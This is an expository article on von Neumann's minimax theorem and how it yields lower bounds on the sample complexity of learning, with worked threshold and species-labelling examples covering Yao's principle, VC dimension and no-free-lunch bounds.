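# Von Neumann's minimax theorem and lower bounds on learning

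## Zero-sum games and the learning problem

Von Neumann's minimax theorem, published in 1928, is a result about two-player games in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Learning theory, which studies how many examples a procedure needs before it can predict well, later adopted the theorem as a way to prove limits. Showing that no procedure can learn some task from a hundred examples requires ruling out every procedure at once. To do this, researchers treat learning as a game in which one player designs the learner and an opponent chooses what it has to learn. They then find one way for the opponent to choose at random that defeats every design. Researchers also use the theorem in the other direction, starting from a learner that works and deriving a random rule that is probably right on each case.

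### Games on a matrix

A zero-sum game with finitely many moves is a table of numbers, usually written as a matrix A. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the number where they cross. The row player wants that number large and the column player wants it small. Take this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
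| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the row player has to announce a move first. If it is Top, the column player replies Right and pays 0. If it is Bottom, the column player replies Left and pays 1. The row player can therefore guarantee a payment of 1 by announcing Bottom. If the column player has to go first instead, the row player replies to Left with Top and receives 3, or to Right with Bottom and receives 2, so the column player chooses Right and pays 2. Each player does better by 1 when moving second, because they can reply to a known move.

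Moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game. For any row and column, the smallest entry in the row is at most the entry where they cross, which is at most the largest entry in the column. This includes the row with the largest minimum and the column with the smallest maximum, so the payoff the row player can guarantee by moving first is at most the payoff the column player can hold them to by moving first.

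Von Neumann closed the gap by letting the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's moves. If the row player chooses row i with probability pᵢ and the column player chooses column j with probability qⱼ, the expected payment is the sum of pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ over all i and j, or pᵀAq for short. The player who goes first now announces the probabilities but keeps the move drawn from them secret.

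Suppose the row player in the example chooses Top with probability p. The expected payment is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against Right, and the column player will choose the column with the smaller payment. Since the first expression rises with p and the second falls, the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/4, where both are 3/2. Now suppose the column player chooses Left with probability q. Top yields 3q and Bottom yields q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q, which are equal at q = 1/2, where both are again 3/2. The row player can announce (1/4, 3/4) and still expect to receive at least 3/2, while the column player can announce (1/2, 1/2) and still expect to pay at most 3/2. This common amount, 3/2, is called the value of the game.

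The minimax theorem is the statement that this happens for every finite matrix:

min over q of max over p of pᵀAq = max over p of min over q of pᵀAq.

The column player commits first on the left, and the row player commits first on the right. With mixed strategies, the two sides are equal when each player has finitely many moves, but they can differ when there are infinitely many. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, point out that the player who moves second doesn't need to mix. Once the opponent's probabilities are fixed, a mixture of replies earns a weighted average of what the single replies earn, and some single reply does at least as well as that average. To find what a mixed strategy guarantees, it is therefore enough to check each of the opponent's finitely many moves.

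The minimax theorem was not obvious in the 1920s. Émile Borel introduced mixed strategies in 1921. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) recounts that Borel worked out symmetric games with three moves a side, and later five. Each time he found that a player could protect himself fully by mixing strategies, but he still expected this to fail for games with more moves. Von Neumann proved the general theorem in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). In a 1953 dispute over priority, he replied that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

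The 1928 proof is long, but there is now a shorter geometric one. Each column is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs against the different rows, so Left is (3, 1) and Right is (0, 2). Mixing the columns produces the points on the segment between these two or, with more columns, a convex set (one that contains the segment between any two of its points). The column player can hold the payment to at most v exactly when this set contains a point with no coordinate above v. Suppose v is too small for that. Then the column mixtures and the region of points with all coordinates at most v are two convex sets that do not meet, so a hyperplane (a line in the two-row case) separates them. Let p be the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the mixtures. No entry of p can be negative, since the region extends to minus infinity in every coordinate and would otherwise cross the hyperplane.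 Rescaled to sum to 1, p is therefore a mixed strategy for the row player. The corner (v, …, v) lies on the far side of the hyperplane from the mixtures, so pᵀAq is at least v for every q. So whenever the column player cannot hold the payment to v, the row player can secure at least v, which leaves no gap between the amounts the two players can guarantee. In the example, the region for v = 3/2 just touches the segment at its midpoint, the separating line runs through both columns, and its perpendicular is (1/4, 3/4), the same strategy that the algebra gave.

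Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear inequalities, also gives a proof of the minimax theorem. The row player wants the largest v such that every entry of pᵀA is at least v, and the column player wants the smallest v such that every entry of Aq is at most v. Von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* that these programs are duals of each other, so the duality theorem makes their optimal values equal. Voorneveld (2024), in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination*, skips the duality theorem and eliminates the unknowns one after another from the column player's inequalities. This proof uses no topology and works over the rational numbers, so a game with rational payoffs has optimal strategies with rational probabilities.

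### The learning problem

Suppose a student watches a harbour inspector throw back undersized fish but isn't told the minimum length. After a while, the student has to predict what the inspector will do with the next fish.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard mathematical version in 1984, and it is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys later work on it. The domain is the set of all possible cases, here all lengths. A hypothesis is a function that labels every point of the domain 0 or 1, where 1 means "thrown back" in this example. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses that could be the true rule, and the learner knows this set. For the fish, it consists of the thresholds h_a, one for each real number a, where h_a(x) = 1 if x < a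 and 0 otherwise. The target is the hypothesis that produces the true labels, and the learner does not know which member of the class it is.

Fish arrive at random according to a data distribution D over the domain, which is also unknown to the learner. A labelled sample is a list of m independent draws from D, each labelled by the target. A learner is a rule that turns any labelled sample into a hypothesis, called the predictor. (Many authors call the target the "concept" and keep "hypothesis" for the learner's output.) The error of the predictor is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh draw from D. The learner may be deterministic, always producing the same predictor from the same sample, or it may toss coins. Singla (2022), in *Yao's Minimax Lemma*, treats a randomised algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones, which makes a randomised learner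 a mixed strategy in exactly the sense above.

The definition of success allows the predictor an error of up to ε, because rare cases may never appear in the sample, and allows the learner to fail with probability up to δ, because the sample may be very unrepresentative. A simple learner for the fish places its cut at the shortest fish that the inspector kept, or predicts "thrown back" for everything if the inspector kept none. The cut never falls below the true limit, so the error exceeds ε only if no fish in the sample came from the band just above the limit that holds a share ε of the catch. Each fish misses that band with probability at most 1 − ε, so the chance that all m fish miss it, and the learner fails, is at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 29 fish are enough.

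The number 29 holds for every limit and every catch, as the definition of learnability requires. A class is learnable with m examples if a single learner, for every target in the class and every data distribution, outputs a predictor with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the least such m. If the learner could be chosen after the target, the requirement would be trivial, because a learner that ignores its sample and always outputs that target succeeds with no examples.

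In game terms, a learner that must work for every target moves first. The trivial learner already knows the target when it moves, so it is the second player. To prove that m examples are too few, one must show that every learner fails on some target, which may differ between learners.

The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its richness, usually measured by its VC dimension, which is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point x: a cut above x gives it the label 1, and a cut at or below x gives it 0. They shatter no pair. If x₁ < x₂, no threshold can give x₁ the label 0 and x₂ the label 1, because any cut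 above x₂ is also above x₁. The VC dimension of thresholds is therefore 1, although the class contains infinitely many hypotheses. The VC dimension is important because, for fixed ε and δ, the sample complexity equals it up to constant factors, a theorem that Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, credit to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth.

### Random targets and random predictors

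Learning theorists call the learner's opponent nature, and nature chooses the target. The smallest possible game between them has a domain with one point, a class that contains both labellings of it, and no examples. The learner answers 0 or 1, and its loss is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The learner's loss is 0 if nature has to reveal the target first, and 1 if the learner has to reveal its answer first. With mixed strategies the value is 1/2. The learner can guarantee an expected loss of 1/2 by tossing a coin, and if nature chooses the target by tossing a coin, no learner, even a randomized one, has expected error below 1/2.

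Nature's mixed strategy is a probability distribution over targets. On a finite domain, with a fixed data distribution and a fixed number of examples, there are finitely many targets and finitely many deterministic learners, so the minimax theorem applies. If every learner, randomised ones included, has expected error at least ε on some target, then there is a single distribution over targets, called a hard distribution, under which every learner has expected error at least ε. The converse holds because an average never exceeds a maximum. Computer scientists call it Yao's principle and use it often.

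Nature sometimes has to randomise over data distributions as well as targets. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) studies learners whose output retains little information about their sample. For thresholds, every learner retains a lot of information on some data distribution, but for each data distribution, some learner retains only a constant amount. Since no single data distribution is hard for all learners, the proof uses a minimax theorem related to von Neumann's to find a probability distribution over data distributions that is.

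A successful learner produces another sort of random hypothesis. Its predictor depends on a random sample, so the predictor is random even when the learner is deterministic. This predictor has small error on average over D, but it can be wrong at a particular point nearly every time. For example, the fish learner sets its cut above the true limit unless the sample contains a fish of exactly the limiting length, so it almost always misclassifies a fish of that length.

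The minimax theorem fixes this. For a fixed target, one player chooses a point of a finite domain, and the other chooses a predictor and wins if the predictor labels the point correctly. Because the learner works for every data distribution, for every distribution over points one of its possible outputs is right with probability at least, say, 2/3. The theorem then gives a single distribution over predictors such that, at every point, a predictor drawn from it is right with probability at least 2/3. Moran and Yehudayoff use this step with the same number. In the fish example, this distribution has to give weight to predictors that the learner would produce from samples crowded around the limit, which the real catch might hardly ever provide.

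The predictors need not come from a learner. For example, suppose each of three predictors is wrong at exactly one of three points, a different point for each predictor. Under any distribution over the points, some point has probability at most 1/3, so the predictor that is wrong there has error at most 1/3. A predictor picked uniformly from the three is right with probability 2/3 at every point. *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (2026) states the general lemma for any finite sets and any success probability, and applies it to Boolean formulas.

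A random target and a random predictor are both probability distributions over functions from the domain to {0, 1}, often over the same class, so they are easy to confuse. In the game against nature, the player who wants errors chooses the hypotheses, and the theorem produces a random target when every learner fails. In the game over points, the player who wants to avoid errors chooses them, and the theorem produces a random predictor when some learner succeeds. A random predictor can still be used to prove a lower bound. If a separate result shows that no distribution over predictors of a certain kind is right at every point with probability 2/3, then no learner that outputs only predictors of that kind can guarantee success.

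## The game between a learner and nature

Fix a finite domain, a data distribution D over it and a number m of examples. A deterministic learner is then a finite list of predictors, one for each labelled sample of size m. The game's matrix has a row for each deterministic learner and a column for each target in the class. The entry err(i, h) is the expected error of learner i when the target is h, meaning the probability that its predictor mislabels a fresh draw from D, averaged over samples drawn from D and labelled by h. The learner picks a row, or a mixture of rows if it is randomised, to minimise this error. Nature picks a column, or a mixture of columns, to maximise it.

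Statisticians have long studied the same game with different names for the players. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game*, nature picks a random process and a statistician picks a rule for turning data into decisions.

A lower bound can be proved with D fixed because a PAC learner must work for every data distribution, so it is enough to find one on which it needs many examples. The entries are expected errors, whereas the PAC definition uses an error ε and a failure probability δ. A learner that meets the PAC definition has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ and error at most 1 otherwise, so its expected error is at most ε + δ. Therefore, if every learner has expected error above 0.15 on some target, no learner achieves ε = 0.1 with δ = 0.05.

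### The averaging direction

Let a randomised learner pick row i with probability rᵢ, and let μ be any distribution over targets, with probability μ(h) on target h. Then the learner's worst-case error satisfies

max over h of Σᵢ rᵢ err(i, h) ≥ Σₕ μ(h) Σᵢ rᵢ err(i, h)

= Σᵢ rᵢ Σₕ μ(h) err(i, h)

≥ min over i of Σₕ μ(h) err(i, h).

The first line holds because a maximum is at least as large as any weighted average, and the second adds up the same terms in another order. The third holds because a weighted average is at least as large as the minimum. So to prove that every learner, randomised or not, has expected error at least 1/6 on some target, it is enough to find one distribution over targets under which every deterministic learner has expected error at least 1/6.

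That check is usually much easier than the original problem. Against a known μ, the best learner uses the sample to work out how probable each remaining target is, then predicts the more probable label at each point. Statisticians call its expected error the Bayes risk, and the smallest worst-case error of any learner the minimax risk. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) develops lower bounds on the Bayes risk, partly because each one is also a lower bound on the minimax risk.

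In a lower bound, it is harmless to assume that nature draws the target from a distribution μ that the learner knows. Knowing μ can only help the learner, so a learner that fails with this knowledge also fails without it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) still describes this as a strong assumption, which makes the Bayes risk a poor guide when reality does not match the learner's prior.

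The three lines require neither the minimax theorem nor a finite matrix. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states the inequality for strategy spaces of any size, with infima and suprema in place of minima and maxima. The averaging direction therefore still holds for infinite classes, where the other half of the theorem can fail.

### The existence direction

When the matrix is finite, von Neumann's theorem turns the inequality into an equality for the best choices on both sides:

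min over r of max over h of Σᵢ rᵢ err(i, h) = max over μ of min over i of Σₕ μ(h) err(i, h).

The left side is the smallest worst-case error that a randomised learner can guarantee. The right side is the error of the best deterministic learner against the worst distribution over targets. Andrew Yao brought this equality into computer science in 1977, with algorithms as rows, inputs as columns and running times as entries. His original version compared the average running times of algorithms that never make a mistake. Many authors now use "Yao's principle" for the inequality alone, which *Minimax Principle*, a page of University of Waterloo lecture notes, calls the "easy (or even perhaps trivial) direction".

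Statisticians knew the equality earlier. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered an experimenter who knows only that the distribution behind the data belongs to a certain class. In one example, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of manufactured units after testing a few of them, without knowing what proportion are defective. Wald distinguished Bayes solutions, which minimise the average risk under some prior (an assumed distribution over the possibilities), from minimax solutions, which minimise the largest risk. He then interpreted the problem as a zero-sum game in von Neumann's sense. Since the players usually had infinitely many strategies, he devoted a chapter to extending von Neumann's theory to such games.

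The prior that makes the smallest average risk as large as possible is called least favourable, and it is the same as the hard distribution. According to a University of St Andrews biography, Wald's first paper on decision problems already included the concept, and opinions differ on how much his work owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper.

The equality means that the averaging method can prove any true lower bound with a suitably hard distribution. So if a researcher has tried several distributions and none gives a lower bound above 0.1, either a better distribution exists or some learner guarantees an error of at most 0.1.

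The theorem does not help much with finding the distribution. Linear programming can find it in principle, but the programs are enormous. With ten points and three examples, there are 20³ = 8,000 labelled sequences and 2¹⁰ possible predictors for each, so the program has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows. In practice, researchers guess a distribution, often using the symmetry of the problem. The learner's best error against a distribution μ is a minimum of functions that are linear in μ, so mixing equally hard distributions never gives an easier one. Averaging a hard distribution over the symmetries of the problem therefore gives a symmetric distribution that is at least as hard.

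Some proofs need the existence direction because they concern an arbitrary problem, for which no one can write down a hard distribution. One example is the claim that solving n separate copies of a problem takes n times as many queries, on average, as solving one copy. The proof only requires that there exists a distribution μ under which one copy takes as many queries on average as it does in the worst case. Given an instance drawn from μ, a solver can place it at a random position among n − 1 other instances that it draws from μ itself, then run an algorithm for n copies on all n. The algorithm can't distinguish the original instance from the others, so on average 1/n of its queries go to that instance. If it solved n copies with fewer than n times the queries needed for one, the solver would therefore solve one copy with fewer queries than μ requires.

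Suruga (2025), in *Direct sum theorems beyond query complexity*, uses this strategy in a framework whose oracles (the sources that answer queries) may give random answers, which lets it cover both query algorithms and PAC learning. The strategy applies directly when the distribution of instances is part of the problem. For algorithms that must succeed on every input, Suruga first proves a version of the minimax theorem.

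### Three thresholds on two points

Suppose the harbour inspector's fish come in only two lengths, a and the shorter b, and each makes up half the catch. The inspector throws back neither, only b, or both. If we write a's label first, the possible targets are 00, 01 and 11. The learner sees one labelled fish.

Two of the four possible samples determine the target. If a has label 1, then the shorter b does too, and the target is 11. If b has label 0, then a does too, and the target is 00. The sample a = 0 is consistent with targets 00 and 01, and the sample b = 1 is consistent with 01 and 11. Let p be the probability that the learner predicts b = 1 after seeing a = 0, and let q be the probability that it predicts a = 1 after seeing b = 1.

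If the target is 00, the learner can go wrong only when it sees a, which happens half the time. It then predicts b = 1 with probability p, and since b is half the catch, the mistake adds 1/2 to the error. The expected error is p/4. If the target is 11, the learner can go wrong only when it sees b, and its expected error is (1 − q)/4. If the target is 01, both samples are ambiguous and the expected error is (1 − p + q)/4. The deterministic learners, for which p and q are 0 or 1, form this matrix:

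| Learner | Target 00 | Target 01 | Target 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, q = 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| p = 0, q = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| p = 1, q = 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The full matrix has 4⁴ = 256 rows, because a learner can output any of four predictors after each of four samples. Each of the other 252 learners contradicts the data or something that could be deduced from it, and does no better on any target than one of these four.

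Every row contains an entry of at least 1/4, so no deterministic learner can guarantee an error below 1/4. A randomised learner can do better by making its three errors equal. Setting p = 1 − q = 1 − p + q gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, which makes each error 1/6. The learner can do this by playing the third row with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

No learner can guarantee an error below 1/6. The three errors sum to 1/2 whatever p and q are, so if nature picks the target uniformly at random, the average error is exactly 1/6. The learner's strategy guarantees an error of at most 1/6, so it and nature's uniform choice are both optimal.

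All four deterministic learners have expected error 1/6 against the uniform distribution, so each is a best reply to it, but none guarantees 1/6 on every target. A Bayes solution for the least favourable prior therefore need not be minimax. Considering only deterministic learners is enough to prove a lower bound, but a learner may have to randomize to reach it.

Other distributions over targets give valid but weaker bounds. Suppose the targets 00, 01 and 11 have probabilities u, v and w. After seeing a = 0, the learner does best to guess the likelier of 00 and 01, and it is wrong when the other is the target. The same holds for 01 and 11 after seeing b = 1. The best learner's expected error is therefore (min(u, v) + min(v, w))/4. Choosing between 00 and 01 with a fair coin gives only 1/8. Swapping a with b and 0 with 1 exchanges 00 and 11 and leaves 01 unchanged, so by symmetry nature can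 take u = w. The expected error is then min(u, v)/2, which is largest when all three probabilities are 1/3.

For this class, the uniform distribution remains the hardest as the sample grows. With m examples, the learner is in doubt only if every fish has the same length, and the value of the game falls to 1/(3 · 2ᵐ). With five examples the expected error is 1/96, so the learner needs six to get below 1%. The result also gives a PAC lower bound. With one example, these learners' predictors have error either 0 or 1/2, so an expected error of 1/6 means a failure probability of 1/3. No learner with one example can therefore achieve ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.3.

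Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes a graph that makes the number 1/6 easy to see. Each target is a node, and an edge joins two targets that differ at exactly one point. Here the graph is a path from 00 through 01 to 11. An edge represents a situation in which the learner knows every label but one and two targets remain possible. The learner points the edge towards the target it predicts, so it makes a mistake when the true target is at the tail. Each edge adds one mistake, two in total, so a deterministic learner makes at least one full mistake on some target. A randomised learner can spread the two mistakes evenly over the three targets, with an expected 2/3 of a mistake on each. Since the hidden point is equally likely to be a or b, the probability of mislabelling it is 1/3. The learner already knows the label of the other point, which carries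 half the probability, so the expected error is 1/6.

The same counting works for any finite class and any n points with one label hidden at random. Let U be a set of labellings that the class allows, and let P be the number of partial labellings, with one label blanked out, that can be completed to a member of U. The learner gives one answer for each partial labelling, and this answer is right for at most one member of U. If the target is uniform over U and each of its n labels is hidden in turn, the learner therefore gets at most P/|U| of them right on average. In the example, there are four partial labellings and three targets, so the learner averages at most 4/3 correct answers out of 2, and the error on the hidden label is again at least 1/3.

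In *Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning*, Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024) use Hall's marriage theorem, a criterion for when one side of a network can be matched to the other, to prove that the best such bound is exact. They call the resulting quantity the Hall complexity. For finite classes, this result means the hard distribution in this game can always be uniform over a well-chosen set of targets. They also prove a corresponding formula for data that no hypothesis in the class fits perfectly, but, as *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transductive Learning* (2026) points out, they do not bound it by a dimension of the class.

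Asilis and colleagues also construct an optimal learner that draws its prediction at random from a posterior, the prior updated on the sample. In the three-threshold example, the prior that gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3 has probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. After the sample a = 0, for instance, 01 is twice as probable as 00. This prior is not the hard distribution, and as a strategy for nature it guarantees an error of only 1/8.

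### A different hard distribution for each error level

The matrix above fixes the number of examples, and the theorem gives the worst distribution for that number. More often, researchers fix a tolerable error and ask how many examples or queries a learner needs to reach it. Each choice of error then defines a different game, and a distribution that is hard in one may be easy in another.

Suppose that a class contains points with yes-or-no labels, and that the label of one point z is a known function f of the labels of the others. A learner may query the other labels one at a time and must then predict the label of z. Its bias is γ if it errs with probability (1 − γ)/2, so a coin toss has bias 0 and a learner that is always right has bias 1. Let R(f) be the number of queries that the best randomised learner needs to have error at most 1/3 on every target.

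By Yao's principle, there is a distribution under which an error of 1/3 requires R(f) queries. But with probability 0.1, this distribution might produce a trivial target that the learner recognises after one query. This matters little in a single game, but suppose a proof uses 50 independent draws from the distribution, all with the same label at z, and the learner has to find this common label. The chance that no draw is trivial is 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, so the learner can almost always find the label by looking for a trivial draw. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) asks whether a single distribution can be hard at every level of bias.

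In the strongest sense, the answer is no. The counterexample combines two functions. Let the points other than z be one switch, a block of 101 points and a block of 101² = 10,201 points. If the switch has label 0, the label of z is the parity of the first block, which is 1 when an odd number of its labels are 1. If the switch has label 1, the label of z is the majority label of the second block. When the labels are coin tosses, a learner that has seen 100 of the 101 labels in the first block still has only an even chance of guessing the parity. For the majority, repeating the label of one random point in the second block already has a bias of at least 1/10,201, but getting the error down to 1/3 takes a number of queries proportional to 10,201.

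Every distribution over targets is far too easy at one of the two levels. If it gives some positive probability to targets with switch label 1, a learner can query the switch, then query one random point of the large block if the label is 1 and toss a coin if it is 0. Two queries then give the learner a small positive bias, which would require at least 101 in the worst case. If the distribution gives these targets no probability, 101 queries always find the parity and leave no error, whereas in the worst case even an error of 1/3 requires thousands of queries.

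Ben-David and Blais prove a slightly weaker statement. For every non-constant f there is a single distribution μ such that, for every γ, a learner with bias γ against μ needs at least cγ²R(f) queries, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on f or γ. The factor γ² appears because running a learner with bias γ about 1/γ² times and taking a majority vote brings the error below 1/3, so achieving bias γ in the worst case always takes at least about γ²R(f) queries. In the parity and majority example, the guarantee is strong for constant γ but falls to a constant number of queries at γ = 1/101, where the worst case requires at least 101. The distribution μ must also be balanced between the two labels of z, because otherwise a learner could get a positive bias without any queries by always predicting the more common label.

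Yao's principle fixes the number of queries and uses the error as the payoff, or fixes the error and uses the number of queries. In their proof, Ben-David and Blais instead use the ratio of the expected number of queries to a score that measures success. If the score of a mixture of two learners is the average of their scores, the ratio for the mixture lies between the two learners' ratios. Von Neumann's theorem does not cover ratios, but Maurice Sion's 1958 generalisation does when they have this property. It yields one distribution under which every learner's ratio, whatever its score, is at least the value of the game.

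The natural score is the ratio of queries to bias, but it can be far smaller than the number of queries the learner needs. Consider a majority function on n labels where the two sides always differ by at least about √n. One query gives a bias of about 1/√n, so the ratio is only about √n, although an error of 1/3 requires on the order of n queries. Dividing by the squared bias instead would account properly for repetition, but a mixture of two learners can then have a worse ratio than either one. For example, a learner with 1 query and bias 0.1 and another with 100 queries and bias 1 both have a ratio of 100. An equal mixture of them uses 50.5 queries on average and has bias 0.55, so its ratio is about 167.

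The solution is to use a forecasting algorithm, which outputs the probability x it assigns to the label being 1. Its score is 1 − √((1 − x)/x) if the label is 1 and 1 − √(x/(1 − x)) if the label is 0. A forecast of 1/2 scores 0 either way. A forecast of 0.9 scores 2/3 if the label is 1 and −2 if it is 0. If such forecasts are right nine times in ten, their average score is 0.9 × 2/3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. In general, a learner with bias γ can be turned into a forecaster with an expected score of at least γ²/2. The score therefore behaves like the squared bias, but because it is an ordinary expected value, it averages correctly when learners are mixed.

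The score also grows when independent forecasts are combined. To combine k of them, multiply their odds x/(1 − x). If the label is 1, the quantity √((1 − x)/x) for the combined forecast is the product of its values for the separate forecasts, and because the forecasts are independent, its expected value is the product of their expected values. If each forecast has expected score s, the combined forecast therefore has expected score 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, and about 2/s repetitions are enough to exceed 0.85. If a forecaster used far fewer than R(f) queries per unit of score, repeating it would give a small error on every target with fewer than R(f) queries in total, which is impossible. So the value of the ratio game is at least a constant times R(f), and a learner with bias γ, whose score is at least γ²/2, needs at least a constant times γ²R(f) queries.

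However, the right number of repetitions depends on the score at the actual target, which the learner doesn't know. Ben-David and Blais estimate how many queries the algorithm uses on the target and set the number of repetitions accordingly. Their bound holds even when the number of queries is an average under μ. This is a demanding condition because a learner can lower its average by giving up most of the time. For the parity of m labels, a learner that asks for all of them with probability γ and otherwise guesses at random has bias γ and uses γm queries on average.

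They prove similar theorems for communication between two parties, for circuit size, and for quantum algorithms, where repetition is more efficient and the bound is proportional to γ up to logarithmic factors. These theorems lead to a stronger form of Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. The lemma says that if every circuit of a given size gets a function wrong on at least a share δ of its inputs, then there is a distribution, spread over at least a share δ of the inputs, on which much smaller circuits hardly beat a coin toss. In the original lemma, the distribution could depend on how small the circuits' advantage over the coin had to be, while in the new version one distribution works for every advantage. All of these results are about computing a single yes-or-no answer, so they apply to a learner that predicts one label, but not directly to one that outputs a whole predictor.

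## How many examples a class requires

Solving the game for the three thresholds required a full description of the class, but a general lower bound needs only the class's VC dimension d. A class with VC dimension d shatters some set of d points, so every combination of labels on those points is possible. If nature chooses each label by a separate fair coin toss, the labels a learner has seen give it no information about the rest.

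Thresholds have VC dimension 1, which is too small to show this well. Suppose instead that the harbour inspector decides which fish to throw back by species, and may choose any set of species. With eleven species, the class contains 2¹¹ = 2,048 hypotheses and has VC dimension 11.

### No free lunch

Suppose ten species are equally common, a separate fair coin flip sets the label of each, and a learner sees five labeled fish. At least five species are then missing from the sample. Each of these makes up a tenth of all fish, and the learner mislabels it with probability 1/2 whatever it predicts, so the expected error is at least 5 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is an average over all the targets that the coin flips can produce, so the learner's expected error is at least 1/4 on at least one of them.

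On that target, the learner's error also exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Call this probability p. Since the error is never more than 1, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves this bound for every class and every m up to d/2. A class with infinite VC dimension is therefore not PAC learnable, because for any number of examples, the class shatters a set twice as large.

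Textbooks call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. One version, which Sutherland credits to Wolpert, counts only the points outside the sample. Every learner, even one that ignores its data, mislabels exactly half of these points when averaged over all labellings. Some people have read this as a challenge to science as a whole. Sutherland replies that the average weights all labellings equally, and that we know from experience that some kinds of hypotheses work better than others.

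The VC dimension of a class does not show whether its rules are useful in practice. For example, we can flip the labels that every threshold rule gives to the same arbitrary set of lengths. The new class still has VC dimension 1 and is as easy to learn as the original, although no inspector would use any of its rules.

### One common species and ten rare ones

The bound d/2 does not grow as the tolerable error ε shrinks. To get a bound that does, nature uses coin tosses to label only rare points and puts most of the probability on one point whose label is already known, so the learner gains nothing from most of its sample.

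Suppose the class shatters d points. Nature gives one of them probability 1 − 8ε and a fixed label, divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1 points, and labels each of those by a fair coin flip. If the learner has m ≤ (d − 1)/(16ε) examples, an average of 8εm ≤ (d − 1)/2 of them fall on these rare points, so on average at least (d − 1)/2 rare points are missing from the sample. The learner mislabels each missing point with probability 1/2, which makes at least (d − 1)/4 mistakes on average. Each mistake adds 8ε/(d − 1) to the error, so the expected error is at least 2ε.

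The error on the rare points is at most 8ε. If it exceeds ε with probability p, its expected value is at most 8εp + ε(1 − p), which is at least 2ε only if p ≥ 1/7. So for some target the learner's error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7, and no learner with at most (d − 1)/(16ε) examples can achieve error ε with a failure probability δ below 1/7.

For the eleven species and ε = 0.01, the common species makes up 92% of the catch and each of the rare ones 0.8%. The formula gives 62 examples. On average, about five of 62 fish belong to rare species, so at least five of the ten rare species are missing and the learner gets at least 2.5 of them wrong. The same distribution also shows that 86 examples are too few, because a given rare species is missing from m fish with probability 0.992ᵐ, which stays above 1/2 up to m = 86. The formula gives a smaller number because it counts every rare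 fish as a new species.

This argument uses only the averaging direction, so it does not need von Neumann's theorem. It also places no limit on the learner's computing time or on which predictors the learner may output.

The formula is useless for thresholds, where d − 1 = 0, and it doesn't grow as δ shrinks. An argument with a single coin flip fixes both problems. Suppose two targets agree on a common length and differ on a rare one that makes up slightly more than ε of the catch, and nature picks between them with a fair coin. If the rare length is missing from the sample, the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error above ε. On at least one of the two targets, the learner therefore fails with probability at least half the chance that the rare length is missing, which is nearly (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 21 examples are too few. The learner that placed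 its cut at the shortest fish the inspector kept needed 29, so it is close to the best possible.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved the bound in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989), using one heavy point and d − 1 rare ones. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth had already shown that a learner needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d examples, with d and 1/ε in separate terms. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved a bound containing their product, (d − 1)/(32ε), for δ up to 1/100. Their constant is half the one above because they first consider only samples that miss at least half of the rare points, and then have to account for the chance that a sample doesn't. Devroye and Lugosi improved the constant to 1/12 for δ up to 1/20 in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (1995), which gives 83 examples for the eleven species.

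An older lower bound, which Antos and Lugosi (1998) credit to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, applies to the expected error. If each rare point has probability 1/m, it is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, about 1/e, so the expected error is about (d − 1)/(2em). Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth constructed a learner whose expected error is at most d/m for every target and data distribution. With eleven species, a learner therefore needs more than 182 examples to get the expected error down to 0.01, and 1,100 are enough.

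### Does it help to know the catch?

In all of these arguments, nature randomises only the labels. The probabilities of the species stay fixed, so the bounds hold even if the learner knows those probabilities exactly. In *Smart PAC-Learners*, Darnstädt and Simon (2010) call the data distribution with one heavy point "fiendish" and ask what happens when the actual distribution is less fiendish. A learner that knows such a distribution might need far fewer examples than one that doesn't.

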